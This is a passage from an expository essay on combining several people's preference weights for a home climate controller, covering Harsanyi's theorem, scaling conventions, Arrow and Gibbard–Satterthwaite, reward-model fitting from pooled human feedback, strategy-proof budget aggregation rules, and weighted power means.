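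The theorem also concerns preferences between gambles, while the installer asked about swings. Ana's scores for the energy-saving policy E and for K average 0.56, so under the theorem she should prefer a coin toss between them to M. If she would rather have M for certain, her weighted sum is not her utility in Harsanyi's sense. A nonlinear function of that sum might be, but adding up several people's nonlinear scores doesn't reduce to a single weight vector.

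Sen and John Weymark object that utilities inferred from choices under risk need not measure well-being, so maximizing their sum need not be utilitarian. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory offered one, so the dispute is mostly verbal. Her defence covers the scale for one person and deliberately leaves aside how to compare scales between people, which the installer needs to know.

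Others doubt that a group should maximise expected utility. If the group is indifferent between giving Ana or Ben the only warm bedroom, the premises imply that it is also indifferent between choosing one of them outright and tossing a coin, although many people would think the coin toss fairer.

### What scaling to 1 assumes

Ana would rank the policies in the same order if her weights were 6, 3 and 1 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total of her weights is arbitrary when only she is choosing. When several people's weights are averaged, each person's total determines how much that person counts. By scaling everyone's weights to sum to 1, the installer assumes that moving all three objectives from worst to best is worth the same to Ana, Ben and Chloe.

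This is an interpersonal comparison, and it may be wrong. If Chloe has asthma and Ana hardly notices her surroundings, the full move could be worth far more to Chloe. The total favours V, the policy that ventilates hard, even if the move is worth only slightly more than 1.3 times as much to Chloe as to each of the others. None of the elicitation methods could have revealed this difference, because in all of them Chloe compares her own gains only with each other.

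Unit-length scaling makes the squares of a person's weights sum to 1. In the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, people compared profiles whose squared scores sum to 1. A person's best such profile is worth the length of her weight vector, so scaling the length to 1 gives everyone's ideal profile the same value. This doesn't hold for the household's policies.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave axioms for another scaling, relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. Under this scaling, Ana's scores for the four policies are 1 for E, 0.60 for M, 0.46 for K and 0 for V. Scaling weights to sum to 1 is the same procedure with two imaginary policies added to the list, one with the best value on every objective and one with the worst.

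Cost-benefit analysts use another scale, money. Ana's weight of 0.6 on a €60 swing means that all three swings together are worth €100 a month to her. The same calculation gives €300 for Ben and €600 for Chloe. The table shows each person's share of influence, under each scaling, over weights that sum to 1.

| What the scaling makes equal | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
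| Value of moving everything from worst to best | 33% | 33% | 33% | K |
| Length of the weight vector | 34% | 35% | 31% | K |
| Gap between best and worst available policy | 34% | 41% | 25% | K |
| Value of a euro | 10% | 30% | 60% | V |

The monetary scale gives Chloe most of the influence because she cares least about the bill. If she cares least because she is rich, a euro means less to her than to Ana, so counting their euros equally overstates Chloe's gains.

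K wins under the other three scalings, but at least one of these wins depends on which policies are listed. Suppose the installer withdraws V. Chloe's best policy is now M, and Ana's worst is K. If we rescale each person's scores so that their best policy gets 1 and their worst gets 0, M beats K by 1.70 to 1.64 in total, although nobody has changed an answer about either policy. With weights that sum to 1, K still wins. So relative utilitarianism needs a fixed list of options, which an installer who keeps adding and removing policies doesn't have.

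### Does a shared scale mean anything?

Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, argues that giving scores the same numerical range doesn't make them comparable. Rescaling matches the end points of the scales, but 0.1 on a cost scale need not be worth as much as 0.1 on a safety scale. He raises the same objection to money, since a euro need not be worth the same to two people.

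Swing weights resolve much of this objection for a single respondent, because she can check whether she would accept the trade-offs they imply. Nobody can check trade-offs between people this way, because nobody experiences both Ana's cold bedroom and Ben's. Wolfert is therefore right about comparisons between people, and the objection applies to every row of the table.

Wolfert's remedy is to convert each person's scores on each objective to standard scores, which measure how far a score lies from the mean in units of the typical spread, and then take a weighted average. This replaces one convention with another. If the mean and spread are calculated from the available policies, K wins when all four are available and M wins once V is removed, as under relative utilitarianism. The installer would also have to recalculate the household's swing weights, as he would after a change of range.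 Wolfert's final formula still includes a weight for each person, which someone has to choose.

### The majority prefers M

M beats every other policy by two votes to one. Ana and Chloe prefer it to K, Ana and Ben prefer it to V, and Ben and Chloe prefer it to E. An option that wins all its pairwise votes is a Condorcet winner, and many people would expect a household to choose it.

Averaging the weights selects K because it counts how much each person gains or loses. K is 0.19 better than M for Ben, while M is 0.055 better for Ana and 0.105 better for Chloe, so Ben's gain exceeds the two losses by 0.03. Majority rule ignores the size of gains and losses, so it would select M even if M left the rooms dangerously cold for Ben and the other two barely noticed a difference. But the case for K assumes that Ben's units are about as large as the others'. If they are worth less than 84% as much,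 M has the higher total. The margin is so small that Ana and Chloe could reasonably say the installer has no evidence precise enough to overrule them.

Majority votes can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose M is unavailable and Chloe's weights are (0.35, 0.05, 0.60), so she prefers V to E and E to K. Then E beats K, K beats V, and V beats E, each by two votes to one.

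Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. With at least three options, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of individual rankings and always produce a consistent group ranking
- rank one option above another whenever everyone does
- rank two options using only people's rankings of those two
- avoid making one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail

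Majority rule fails the consistency requirement. The theorem does not apply to mean weights because they use more information than rankings. Two people with the same ranking can give different weights, and that difference can change the group's choice.

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds with numerical scores if the group's ranking must stay the same when someone multiplies all her scores by a positive number. The reason for this requirement is that multiplying her scores doesn't change her own preferences. It rules out adding scores, since multiplying Chloe's by 1.4 changes the winner. The installer can add scores only if he can compare the sizes of different people's gains. He doesn't need to compare the levels of their scores, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores raises every policy's total equally.

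Even with such comparisons, adding utilities is not the only option. Keeney and Kirkwood (1975) used weaker conditions than Harsanyi's and derived a formula that can include products of people's utilities as well as their sum. Products let a group favour options under which people do about equally well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying utilities favours the first option.

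Multiplying the household's scores gives M 0.125 and K 0.121, so M wins. M would still win if all of Chloe's scores were 1.4 times as large, because every product would grow by the same factor. Multiplying therefore avoids comparing units between people, but the installer has to choose a zero point for each person, and that choice can change the winner. If he sets each person's worst available policy to 0 and her best to 1, K wins by 0.153 to 0.141.

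*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a related reason to add people's scores. Comparisons between options can't reveal where the zero of anyone's scale is, because adding a constant to all of a person's scores leaves her choices unchanged. The paper shows that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant ranks options the same way for every set of scores that fits such data.

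### When people agree for opposite reasons

All these arguments assume that people agree on what each policy will do. Suppose Ben is away for a year, and a company offers Ana and Chloe a controller that will behave like E if electricity becomes expensive and like V if it becomes cheap. Ana is 90% sure prices will rise, and Chloe is 90% sure they will fall. By their own estimates, the new controller is worth 0.63 to Ana and 0.71 to Chloe, so both prefer it to M, which is worth 0.50 to each.

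Their beliefs can't both be right. If the chances are even, the controller is worth 0.46 to Ana and 0.49 to Chloe, so both would be better off with M. No single probability makes the controller better than M for both. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity because it depends on people disagreeing about the facts.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by using lotteries with stated probabilities. If people have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities, a group that maximises expected utility generally can't respect every unanimous preference. According to Greaves, Mongin and d'Aspremont argue that people have authority over their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. The installer can apply this argument by getting one forecast of electricity prices, using it to score the controller on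 cost, comfort and air quality, and averaging only the weights. He would then overrule Ana and Chloe's unanimous choice, and he should show them the forecast first.

### Fitting one score to everybody's choices

Developers of language models usually pool many people's choices between pairs of responses, rather than asking for weights, and fit a single reward model as if one person had made all the choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that can infer Ana's weights from her choices, with β set to 1. When people disagree, this fit combines their preferences without averaging them.

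Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if the model can give each option any score, it ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the other options, averaged over people. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option equals the actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual win rates.

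If each person in the household compares every pair of policies, M wins six of its nine comparisons, K five, V four and E three. Fitting one weight vector to all 18 choices gives weights of about 0.34 for cost and 0.33 each for comfort and air quality, and they also select M. In these weights, Ana counts for 44%, Chloe for 34% and Ben for 21%. Ben's strong preference for K over M counts as one choice, as does Ana's weak preference for M.

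Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the poorest fifth of users and a value of -1 for everyone else, because it wastes their time. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

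Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and the average rank options the same way if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. The two rankings can differ when a few people care far more about one option than about others, as with the grant.

They also tested a case in which the hidden context was the objective. Annotators had judged some pairs of chatbot answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A modified model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the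 low end of that range, reduced the 25% error rate to 13% but was about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

Borda counts also depend on which options people compare. If the installer adds two slightly worse versions of K, all three people rank K above both of them, but only two rank M above them. K then wins 11 comparisons to M's 10. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but the developer still has to define what makes two responses similar.

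### Overruling everyone

If everyone prefers option A to option B, the Borda count ranks A higher, but a fitted reward model may not. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Bradley–Terry fit, and a wide family of similar ones, can rank B higher when the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, which is the form the household's controller uses.

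Their proof uses six options with two features each: a, b, c and a near-copy of each, a′, b′ and c′. A majority ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c from best to worst, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. The minority does because c′ has slightly less of the first feature, and the majority does because it has very slightly more of the second, which they value highly. But the fit depends mostly on the large differences between a, b and c, where the majority's choices push the weight on the first feature up so far that c′ scores below c.

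Averaging the people's own weights could never do this, but the fit can, because the weights that best explain all the choices need not be a mixture of anybody's. The construction relies on a minority with a negative weight on one feature, which the household's scales rule out, so it doesn't show that the installer's fit would go wrong. Ge and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids the problem. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some weight vector could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority votes. In the household it would put M first.

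According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that reward models richer than weighted sums can fail in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm for fitting weighted sums. Its weights go against unanimous and majority preferences less often than those from the standard fit, including on real data.

### How much welfare can pooled choices lose?

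Pooled choices can hide how much people gain. Suppose a fifth of users prefer response A to B by 4 units, and the rest prefer B by 0.49 units. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins half the time, as it would if every user were indifferent. Yet A is better by 0.41 units on average, and collecting more pooled choices would not reveal this.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 5, someone choosing between utilities of 1 and 0 gets it right 99% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

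(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. For some populations, then, no method can be sure of achieving more than about 40% of the best possible average.

For large β, standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about β, twice the minimum. Developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum of about β/2 with or without the constraint. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in pairwise votes, instead of scoring responses. If one option wins all its votes, the method chooses it, so the household would get M.

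This doesn't contradict the case for K. Gölz and colleagues give guarantees for the worst population that could have produced the data, and a method that uses only votes can't detect that Ben's preference is the strong one. In the household, choosing M instead of K would lower the average score by only 2%.

Asking each person slightly more can recover the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population, but one is not. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also finds pairwise choices too limited and argues for comparisons among three options. But when these methods infer strength of preference from a formula with the same β for everyone, they too make an interpersonal comparison.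 Someone who answers carefully seems to have stronger preferences than someone who answers carelessly, so her preferences count for more.

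## Can people gain by overstating their weights?

The installer's question about €24 is easy to exploit. If Ana knows that an answer below €24 will get her M (the middle course) instead of K (the policy that keeps the rooms warm), she can say €20 regardless of how much comfort is worth to her. An aggregation rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, but the arithmetic mean does not meet this condition.

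### What Ana gains by exaggerating

If everyone answers honestly, the mean weights select K, which scores 0.445 for Ana. If she reports (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) instead of her true weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the mean weights select M, which scores 0.50 by her true weights. She gains the equivalent of €5.50 a month, while Ben's score falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

She can do even better by claiming to care only about cost. The mean weights are then (0.43, 0.27, 0.30), and the controller picks her favourite, the energy-saving policy E. Her first exaggeration failed under the geometric mean, but a stronger one works. If she reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), cost gets a weight of 0.55 and the controller also picks E.

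The others can overstate their weights too. If Ana reports (1, 0, 0) and Ben reports (0, 1, 0), the arithmetic mean selects K again. Chloe dislikes K, so she reports (0, 0, 1), and the result is M. Now nobody can gain by changing their report. But the group's weights show only how many people favour each objective, and the installer has learned nothing about how people trade one objective off against another.

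He can't tell from Ana's numbers that she is overstating. She could have honestly given (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) if he had used an elicitation method that exaggerates ratios. A consistency check wouldn't help, because she can give three ratios that fit her false weights perfectly. If he threw out extreme answers, he would also throw out honest answers that his method had exaggerated.

### The median of one number

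Misreporting is easier to prevent when the group has to choose a single number. Suppose the household is setting a thermostat, and Ana wants 18 °C, Chloe 20 °C and Ben 22 °C. The mean is 20 °C, but Ana can lower it to 18 °C by asking for 12 °C. The median is also 20 °C, but she can't lower it by asking for a lower temperature. She can only raise it, by asking for more than 20 °C, which would move it further from the 18 °C she wants.

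This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that if people report only their ideal points, every strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats everyone alike is a median of this kind. The designer can only add fixed ballots, which later authors call phantoms, and must add fewer of them than there are people.

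With two objectives, a weight vector is also a single number, because the second weight is 1 minus the first. With three objectives, the separate medians have to be rescaled to sum to 1, which again gives people an incentive to lie. If Ana reports (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), she gets M instead of K under the rescaled median too, and the group's weights move closer to her true ones.

### Moving phantoms

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to make the medians sum to 1 without rescaling them. It studies how to divide a public budget when each citizen proposes shares that sum to 1, so the mathematics is the same as for weights. Its rules add one more phantom than there are people. All the phantoms start at 0 and move upwards, which raises the medians, until the medians sum to 1.

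The rules in this family differ in how the phantoms move. In the independent-markets rule for three people, the four phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 1. The installer raises t from 0 and, for each objective, takes the median of the three people's weights and the four phantoms.

| t | Phantoms | Cost | Comfort | Air quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
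| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

At t = 1/3, for example, the seven numbers for cost are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1/3, 0.6, 2/3 and 1, and the fourth is 1/3. Each of the group's weights is therefore 1/3, and the controller picks M, which scores 0.50 to K's 0.483.

If Ana reports (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), her weight on cost is still above a third and her other two weights are still below a third. None of the medians changes, so she gets M whether she lies or not.

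Freeman and colleagues prove in two steps that no rule in the family rewards lying. In the first step, the phantoms stay fixed. A false report can then only push each median away from the person's true weight, for the same reason as with the thermostat. The medians may no longer sum to 1, so in the second step the phantoms have to move. That movement can bring the group's weights back towards the person's true weights, but by no more than the first step pushed them away.

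They also describe the independent-markets rule as the outcome of a game. Each person has one credit per objective and may spend any part of each credit. The group's weights are proportional to the total spent on each objective. People spend on the objectives they think have too little weight. Ana spends her cost credit, Ben his comfort credit and Chloe her air-quality credit, so the three weights are equal.

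This method resists lying because it ignores most of what people report. The result would be the same whether Ben's weight on comfort was 0.4 or 0.9, as long as his other weights stayed below a third.

### Closer weights can bring a worse policy

The guarantee covers one particular kind of preference. It assumes that Ana judges the group's weights by their distance from her own,

|g_cost − 0.6| + |g_comfort − 0.3| + |g_air − 0.1|,

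where g is the group's weight vector, and prefers a smaller distance. Under any moving-phantom rule, no false report can make this distance smaller than an honest one would. That is a reasonable assumption about a budget, where the shares are what people receive. Ana receives a policy, and she has no reason to care about the weights except for the policy they select.

Suppose the installer adds a policy S, which keeps the windows shut and scores 0.5 on cost, 0.95 on comfort and 0.04 on air quality. If everyone reports honestly, the independent-markets weights are still a third each, and M beats S by 0.500 to 0.497. If Ana reports (0.6, 0.4, 0), the phantoms stop at t = 0.3 and the weights become (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). S then wins with 0.542, ahead of K with 0.535.

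Her lie increased the distance between the group's weights and her true weights from 0.53 to 0.60, as the theorem allows. But she still gained, because by her true weights S scores 0.589 and M only 0.50. Chloe's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27.

The distance formula matters even for people who do care about the weights themselves. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem of Zhou's about the case where people may have any continuous, convex preferences over the possible outcomes. In that case, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if its results vary in at least two dimensions, as weight vectors for three objectives can.

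### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When people care about the policy, a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s applies. Suppose a rule involves no chance, can select at least three different options, and lets people rank the options in any order. Then either one person always decides the outcome, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Asking for weights instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem if any ranking can still occur.

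In the household, some rankings can't occur, because nobody's weights can put M last. For every weight vector, the scores of E, K and V average at most 0.50, so at least one of them does no better than M. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every non-dictatorial rule for these four policies can be manipulated. But an installer who wants one rule for any set of objectives and policies can't rely on some rankings being impossible.

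The installer can remove the incentive to overstate in two ways, but both have drawbacks. He can pick two policies without looking at anyone's answers and hold a majority vote. Nobody gains by voting for the policy they like less, but he may have left out the best one. Or he can draw a name at random and use that person's favourite policy. Each person then does best by answering honestly, because their answer matters only if their name is drawn. The average scores from the draw are 0.455 for Ana, 0.477 for Ben and 0.458 for Chloe, so if they judge gambles by average score, all three would rather have M for certain.

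### Proportionality and efficiency

If people do judge weights by distance, strategy-proof rules exist, but they must lack some other desirable property. Freeman and colleagues compare two such rules. The utilitarian rule minimises the total distance between the group's weights and everyone's reports. It is strategy-proof if ties are broken suitably. But if 100 people want the whole budget spent on one project and 99 want it all spent on another, the first project gets everything.

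The independent-markets rule would divide that budget 100 to 99. It is proportional in the sense that, when each person puts all their weight on one objective, each objective's weight equals its share of supporters. But it can be wasteful. Suppose two neighbours have the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The rule gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so cost gets less weight than either of them wanted. Both would be closer to their ideal with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

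Brandt and colleagues proved that no rule can be strategy-proof, proportional and Pareto optimal if people judge a result by its total distance from their ideal weights, or by the largest gap on any one objective. If people instead judge a result by the smallest fraction of their ideal weight that any objective receives, maximising the product of everyone's fractions is strategy-proof, efficient and fair. That way of judging may suit someone who can't accept any of her objectives being ignored, but she would still have to care about the weights themselves rather than the policies they produce.

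Proportionality can reduce people's total satisfaction with the group's weights. In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) measure a person's satisfaction by the overlap between her weights and the group's, adding up the smaller of the two for each objective. Suppose Ana and Ben cared only about cost, and Chloe only about air quality. Giving cost all the weight produces a total overlap of 2. A proportional rule must give cost two thirds, so Ana and Ben get 2/3 each, Chloe gets 1/3, and the total is 5/3.

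This is the worst case for three people, so a good proportional rule always achieves at least five sixths of the best total. With more people the loss can grow, but with three objectives the best total is never more than (√3 + 1)/2, or about 1.37, times what such a rule achieves. Cembrano and colleagues introduce a moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, that meets both bounds. No other known rule that is both proportional and strategy-proof ever gives a higher total overlap. For the household, UtilProp, the utilitarian rule and independent markets all give a third each, so the installer wouldn't have to choose between them.

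Proportionality in this sense doesn't cover people who spread their weight over several objectives, as most do. Cembrano and colleagues therefore study a stronger condition, decomposability. Under it, each of n people controls 1/n of the total weight and may not put any of it on an objective whose final weight exceeds what she asked for. They prove that no strategy-proof rule that treats objectives alike can guarantee decomposability.

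The proof uses two people whose ideal weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If both report honestly, the combined weights have to be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first person instead reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24), the combined weights have to equal her report, and their overlap with her ideal rises from 0.667 to 0.708.

We can also judge a strategy-proof rule by how much its weights can differ from the mean, which is the natural choice if everyone is honest. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) shows that with three objectives, the total distance between the independent-markets weights and the mean can reach at least 0.686, which puts about a third of the weight on different objectives. The best rule it proposes, also based on moving phantoms, limits the distance to about 0.667. In the household the distance is only 0.07, but that is enough to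 change the policy.

In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategy-proof rules that don't use moving phantoms. They had hoped such rules might stay closer to a fair division, but they proved that the known limits on closeness apply to any continuous strategy-proof rule that treats all people alike and all objectives alike.

### Annotators with an agenda

Annotators whose choices train a language model may also want to influence its behaviour, and they care about that behaviour rather than the reward weights. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They model each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of features and seek the policy with the highest average reward across annotators.

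They show that a single dishonest annotator can ruin the result of an existing method that maximises this average. In their example, almost everyone wants option A. The dishonest annotator wants option B because it has a trace of one feature, but B also has a lot of a second feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about the second feature, the annotator gets B, and the average reward falls almost to zero. To do this, the annotator must report a weight vector as large as everyone else's combined. With three or more people, scaling each person's weights to sum to 1 would block this manipulation, although smaller ones like Ana's would still work.

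Requiring strategy-proofness greatly limits how well a method can do here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each option its own feature, so that annotators can rank the options in any order, and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategy-proof method must then let one annotator, the dictator, decide, choose between two fixed options, or mix such rules at random. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while all the annotators, including the dictator, value another option almost as much as their own favourite. With k annotators, the dictatorship achieves only about 1/k of the best possible average value.

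This is a worst case, and real groups may do much better. If Ana were the household's dictator, E would still give 80% of the highest total score.

To avoid this limit, they assume that the model can set each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm estimates every annotator's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, annotators could never gain by lying. Because it estimates the weights from choices, an annotator may gain a little, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

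Under this assumption, the household's kind of conflict can't arise. If the installer could set each objective independently, he would give everyone a €60 bill, no uncomfortable hours and fresh air, and wouldn't need any weights. The algorithm suits disagreements over direction, such as whether a chatbot should be formal or casual. In those cases only the sign of the median weight matters, so people gain nothing by exaggerating the size of their own weights.

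### How often do people exaggerate?

A rule that people could manipulate in theory may still work if they don't try to. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this on 120 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. The experimenters assigned each person an ideal division and paid them more the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the mean and half the rescaled median.

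When votes were combined by taking their mean, only 5.7% matched the person's ideal, excluding cases where honesty was the expected strategy. When participants didn't know each other's ideals, the share fell from 21% in the first round to 2.3% in the fifth. 36% of votes matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, which usually meant putting all the money on one project.

Under the rescaled median, 19% of votes were honest. This rule can also reward lying. In one group of ideals, a person who wanted (20, 20, 60) would get (12.5, 12.5, 75) by being honest, but could get exactly what she wanted by reporting (35, 35, 30). Nobody in that position discovered this. Most dishonest votes under this rule had less to do with gain, since about 60% of all votes, honest or not, gave the voter a result at least as good as any other vote would have if everyone else was honest. Some participants said they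 had misreported to irritate the others.

Despite its theoretical weakness, the rescaled median also gave people higher average payoffs than the mean, whose weakness is obvious. People averaged 39 units a round under the rescaled median, compared with 33 under the mean.

These figures probably overstate how much Ana would exaggerate. The participants had no real stake in the projects and played repeatedly for money. They also knew their exact ideal, so a vote that was slightly off counted as dishonest. Ana is answering once, about a house she shares with people she knows, so the first-round figure is the closer comparison. But even in that round, about four in five votes differed from the person's ideal.

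When answers were averaged, people were less honest if they knew each other's ideals. Showing everyone the household's weights before a final round of answers therefore has a drawback, because Ana can see how far she has to exaggerate. The installer could instead let the household discuss the facts and then collect each person's weights privately.

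## Can one set of weights tell a controller what a group wants?

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all answer honestly, the controller can only pick a policy that maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, and a group may want a policy that doesn't maximise any weighted sum.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the installer measures M, the middle course, again and finds that it scores 0.45 on each objective instead of 0.5. That means a €93 bill, 11 uncomfortable hours a week and 1,040 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The scores are now:

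| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (saves energy) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.407 | 0.21 |
| K (keeps rooms warm) | 0.445 | 0.69 | 0.395 | 0.510 | 0.395 |
| V (ventilates hard) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.473 | 0.25 |
| M (middle course) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 |

M is still everyone's second choice and beats each of the others by two votes to one, but no weight vector will make the controller choose it.

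This is because the other three policies average 0.459 on each of cost, comfort and air quality when E counts for 36.8%, K for 28.0% and V for 35.2%. With the same proportions, their weighted scores also average 0.459, whatever the weights are. At least one of the three must score at least that average, which beats M's 0.45. The controller would therefore never choose M, whichever elicitation method and aggregation rule the installer used.

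The policies that no other policy beats on every objective form a frontier. Weighted sums find only the points where the frontier bulges outwards, so they miss M, which lies in a dent. Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026), in *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, point out that the group's best option may lie in a dent like this. On vehicle routing and ship scheduling problems, they compared a search guided by stakeholders' preference scores with one guided by a weighted sum. The preference-guided search did better when stakeholders' preferences conflicted, but its advantage shrank when their preferences were aligned. Some advantage is unsurprising, because their method searches for high values of the same preference score they use to judge the results.

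Their method couldn't find M either unless the household used curved scales instead of linear ones. It converts people's scores to standard scores, as Wolfert proposed, and then averages them. With linear scales, the result is still a weighted sum of cost, comfort and air quality.

### Dividing the controller's time

The controller might be able to switch between policies. If it runs E for 36.8% of the time, K for 28.0% and V for 35.2%, the household gets 0.459 on every objective. Compared with M, the bill is slightly lower, there are fewer uncomfortable hours and the air is fresher, so all three people are better off.

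*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that if a controller can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of people's expected scores. Mixing fills in the dents in the set of achievable results, because any average of two achievable results is then also achievable. This considerably weakens the case for M, because if no weights select a policy, some mixture beats it.

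Critch and Russell's controller mixes policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it from then on. Each member of the household would then expect a score of 0.459, but either Ana or Chloe would end up with 0.395 or less. Switching policies from day to day avoids this, but a warm house takes time to cool down, so the results may differ from the average. Chloe could also still prefer M if she dislikes a day of stale air more than she likes a day of very fresh air.

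Weights also can't determine how the controller should divide its time. With weights of 0.365, 0.303 and 0.332, E, K and V all score 0.459, and so does every division of time between them. The controller could run E all winter and still maximise its objective. If the weights change slightly, one policy will usually score highest and run all the time. The household needs another rule to choose the division.

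### Penalising low scores

Another option is to change the formula. In their study of a university's energy supply, Bergup and colleagues described hypothetical energy systems to the 11 stakeholders and asked when these were equally good overall. They wanted to know whether a gain on one objective could fully make up for a loss on another, as a weighted sum assumes. The stakeholders largely rejected what an additive model implied. The researchers therefore used a weighted power mean,

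V = (Σ w_i v_i^q)^(1/q), with q = 0.2.

When q is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of q penalise low scores more heavily. With the household's mean weights of 0.300, 0.367 and 0.333, the weighted sum ranks K above M, by 0.510 to 0.450. With q = 0.2 and the same weights, K's score falls to 0.410 and M ranks higher.

The stakeholders' preferences could still be represented as a sum, because the power mean ranks options in the same order as Σ w_i v_i^0.2, which is a weighted sum with curved scales. The interviews are therefore better evidence against linear scales than against adding. Most stakeholders also cared more about improvements when performance was poor, which again suggests curved scales. The exponent 0.2 was only a rough estimate from a simplified set of questions, and Bergup and colleagues tested how much their results depended on it.

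### From the average to the worst-off person

The same formula can combine people's scores instead of objectives. For n people, it becomes

W = ((1/n) Σ_p V_p^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the average score, and as q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. As q goes to minus infinity, it becomes the score of the worst-off person. M gives everyone 0.45, so its W is 0.45 for every q, while K's W falls as q falls:

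| q | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −5 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.482 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.395 |
| M | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

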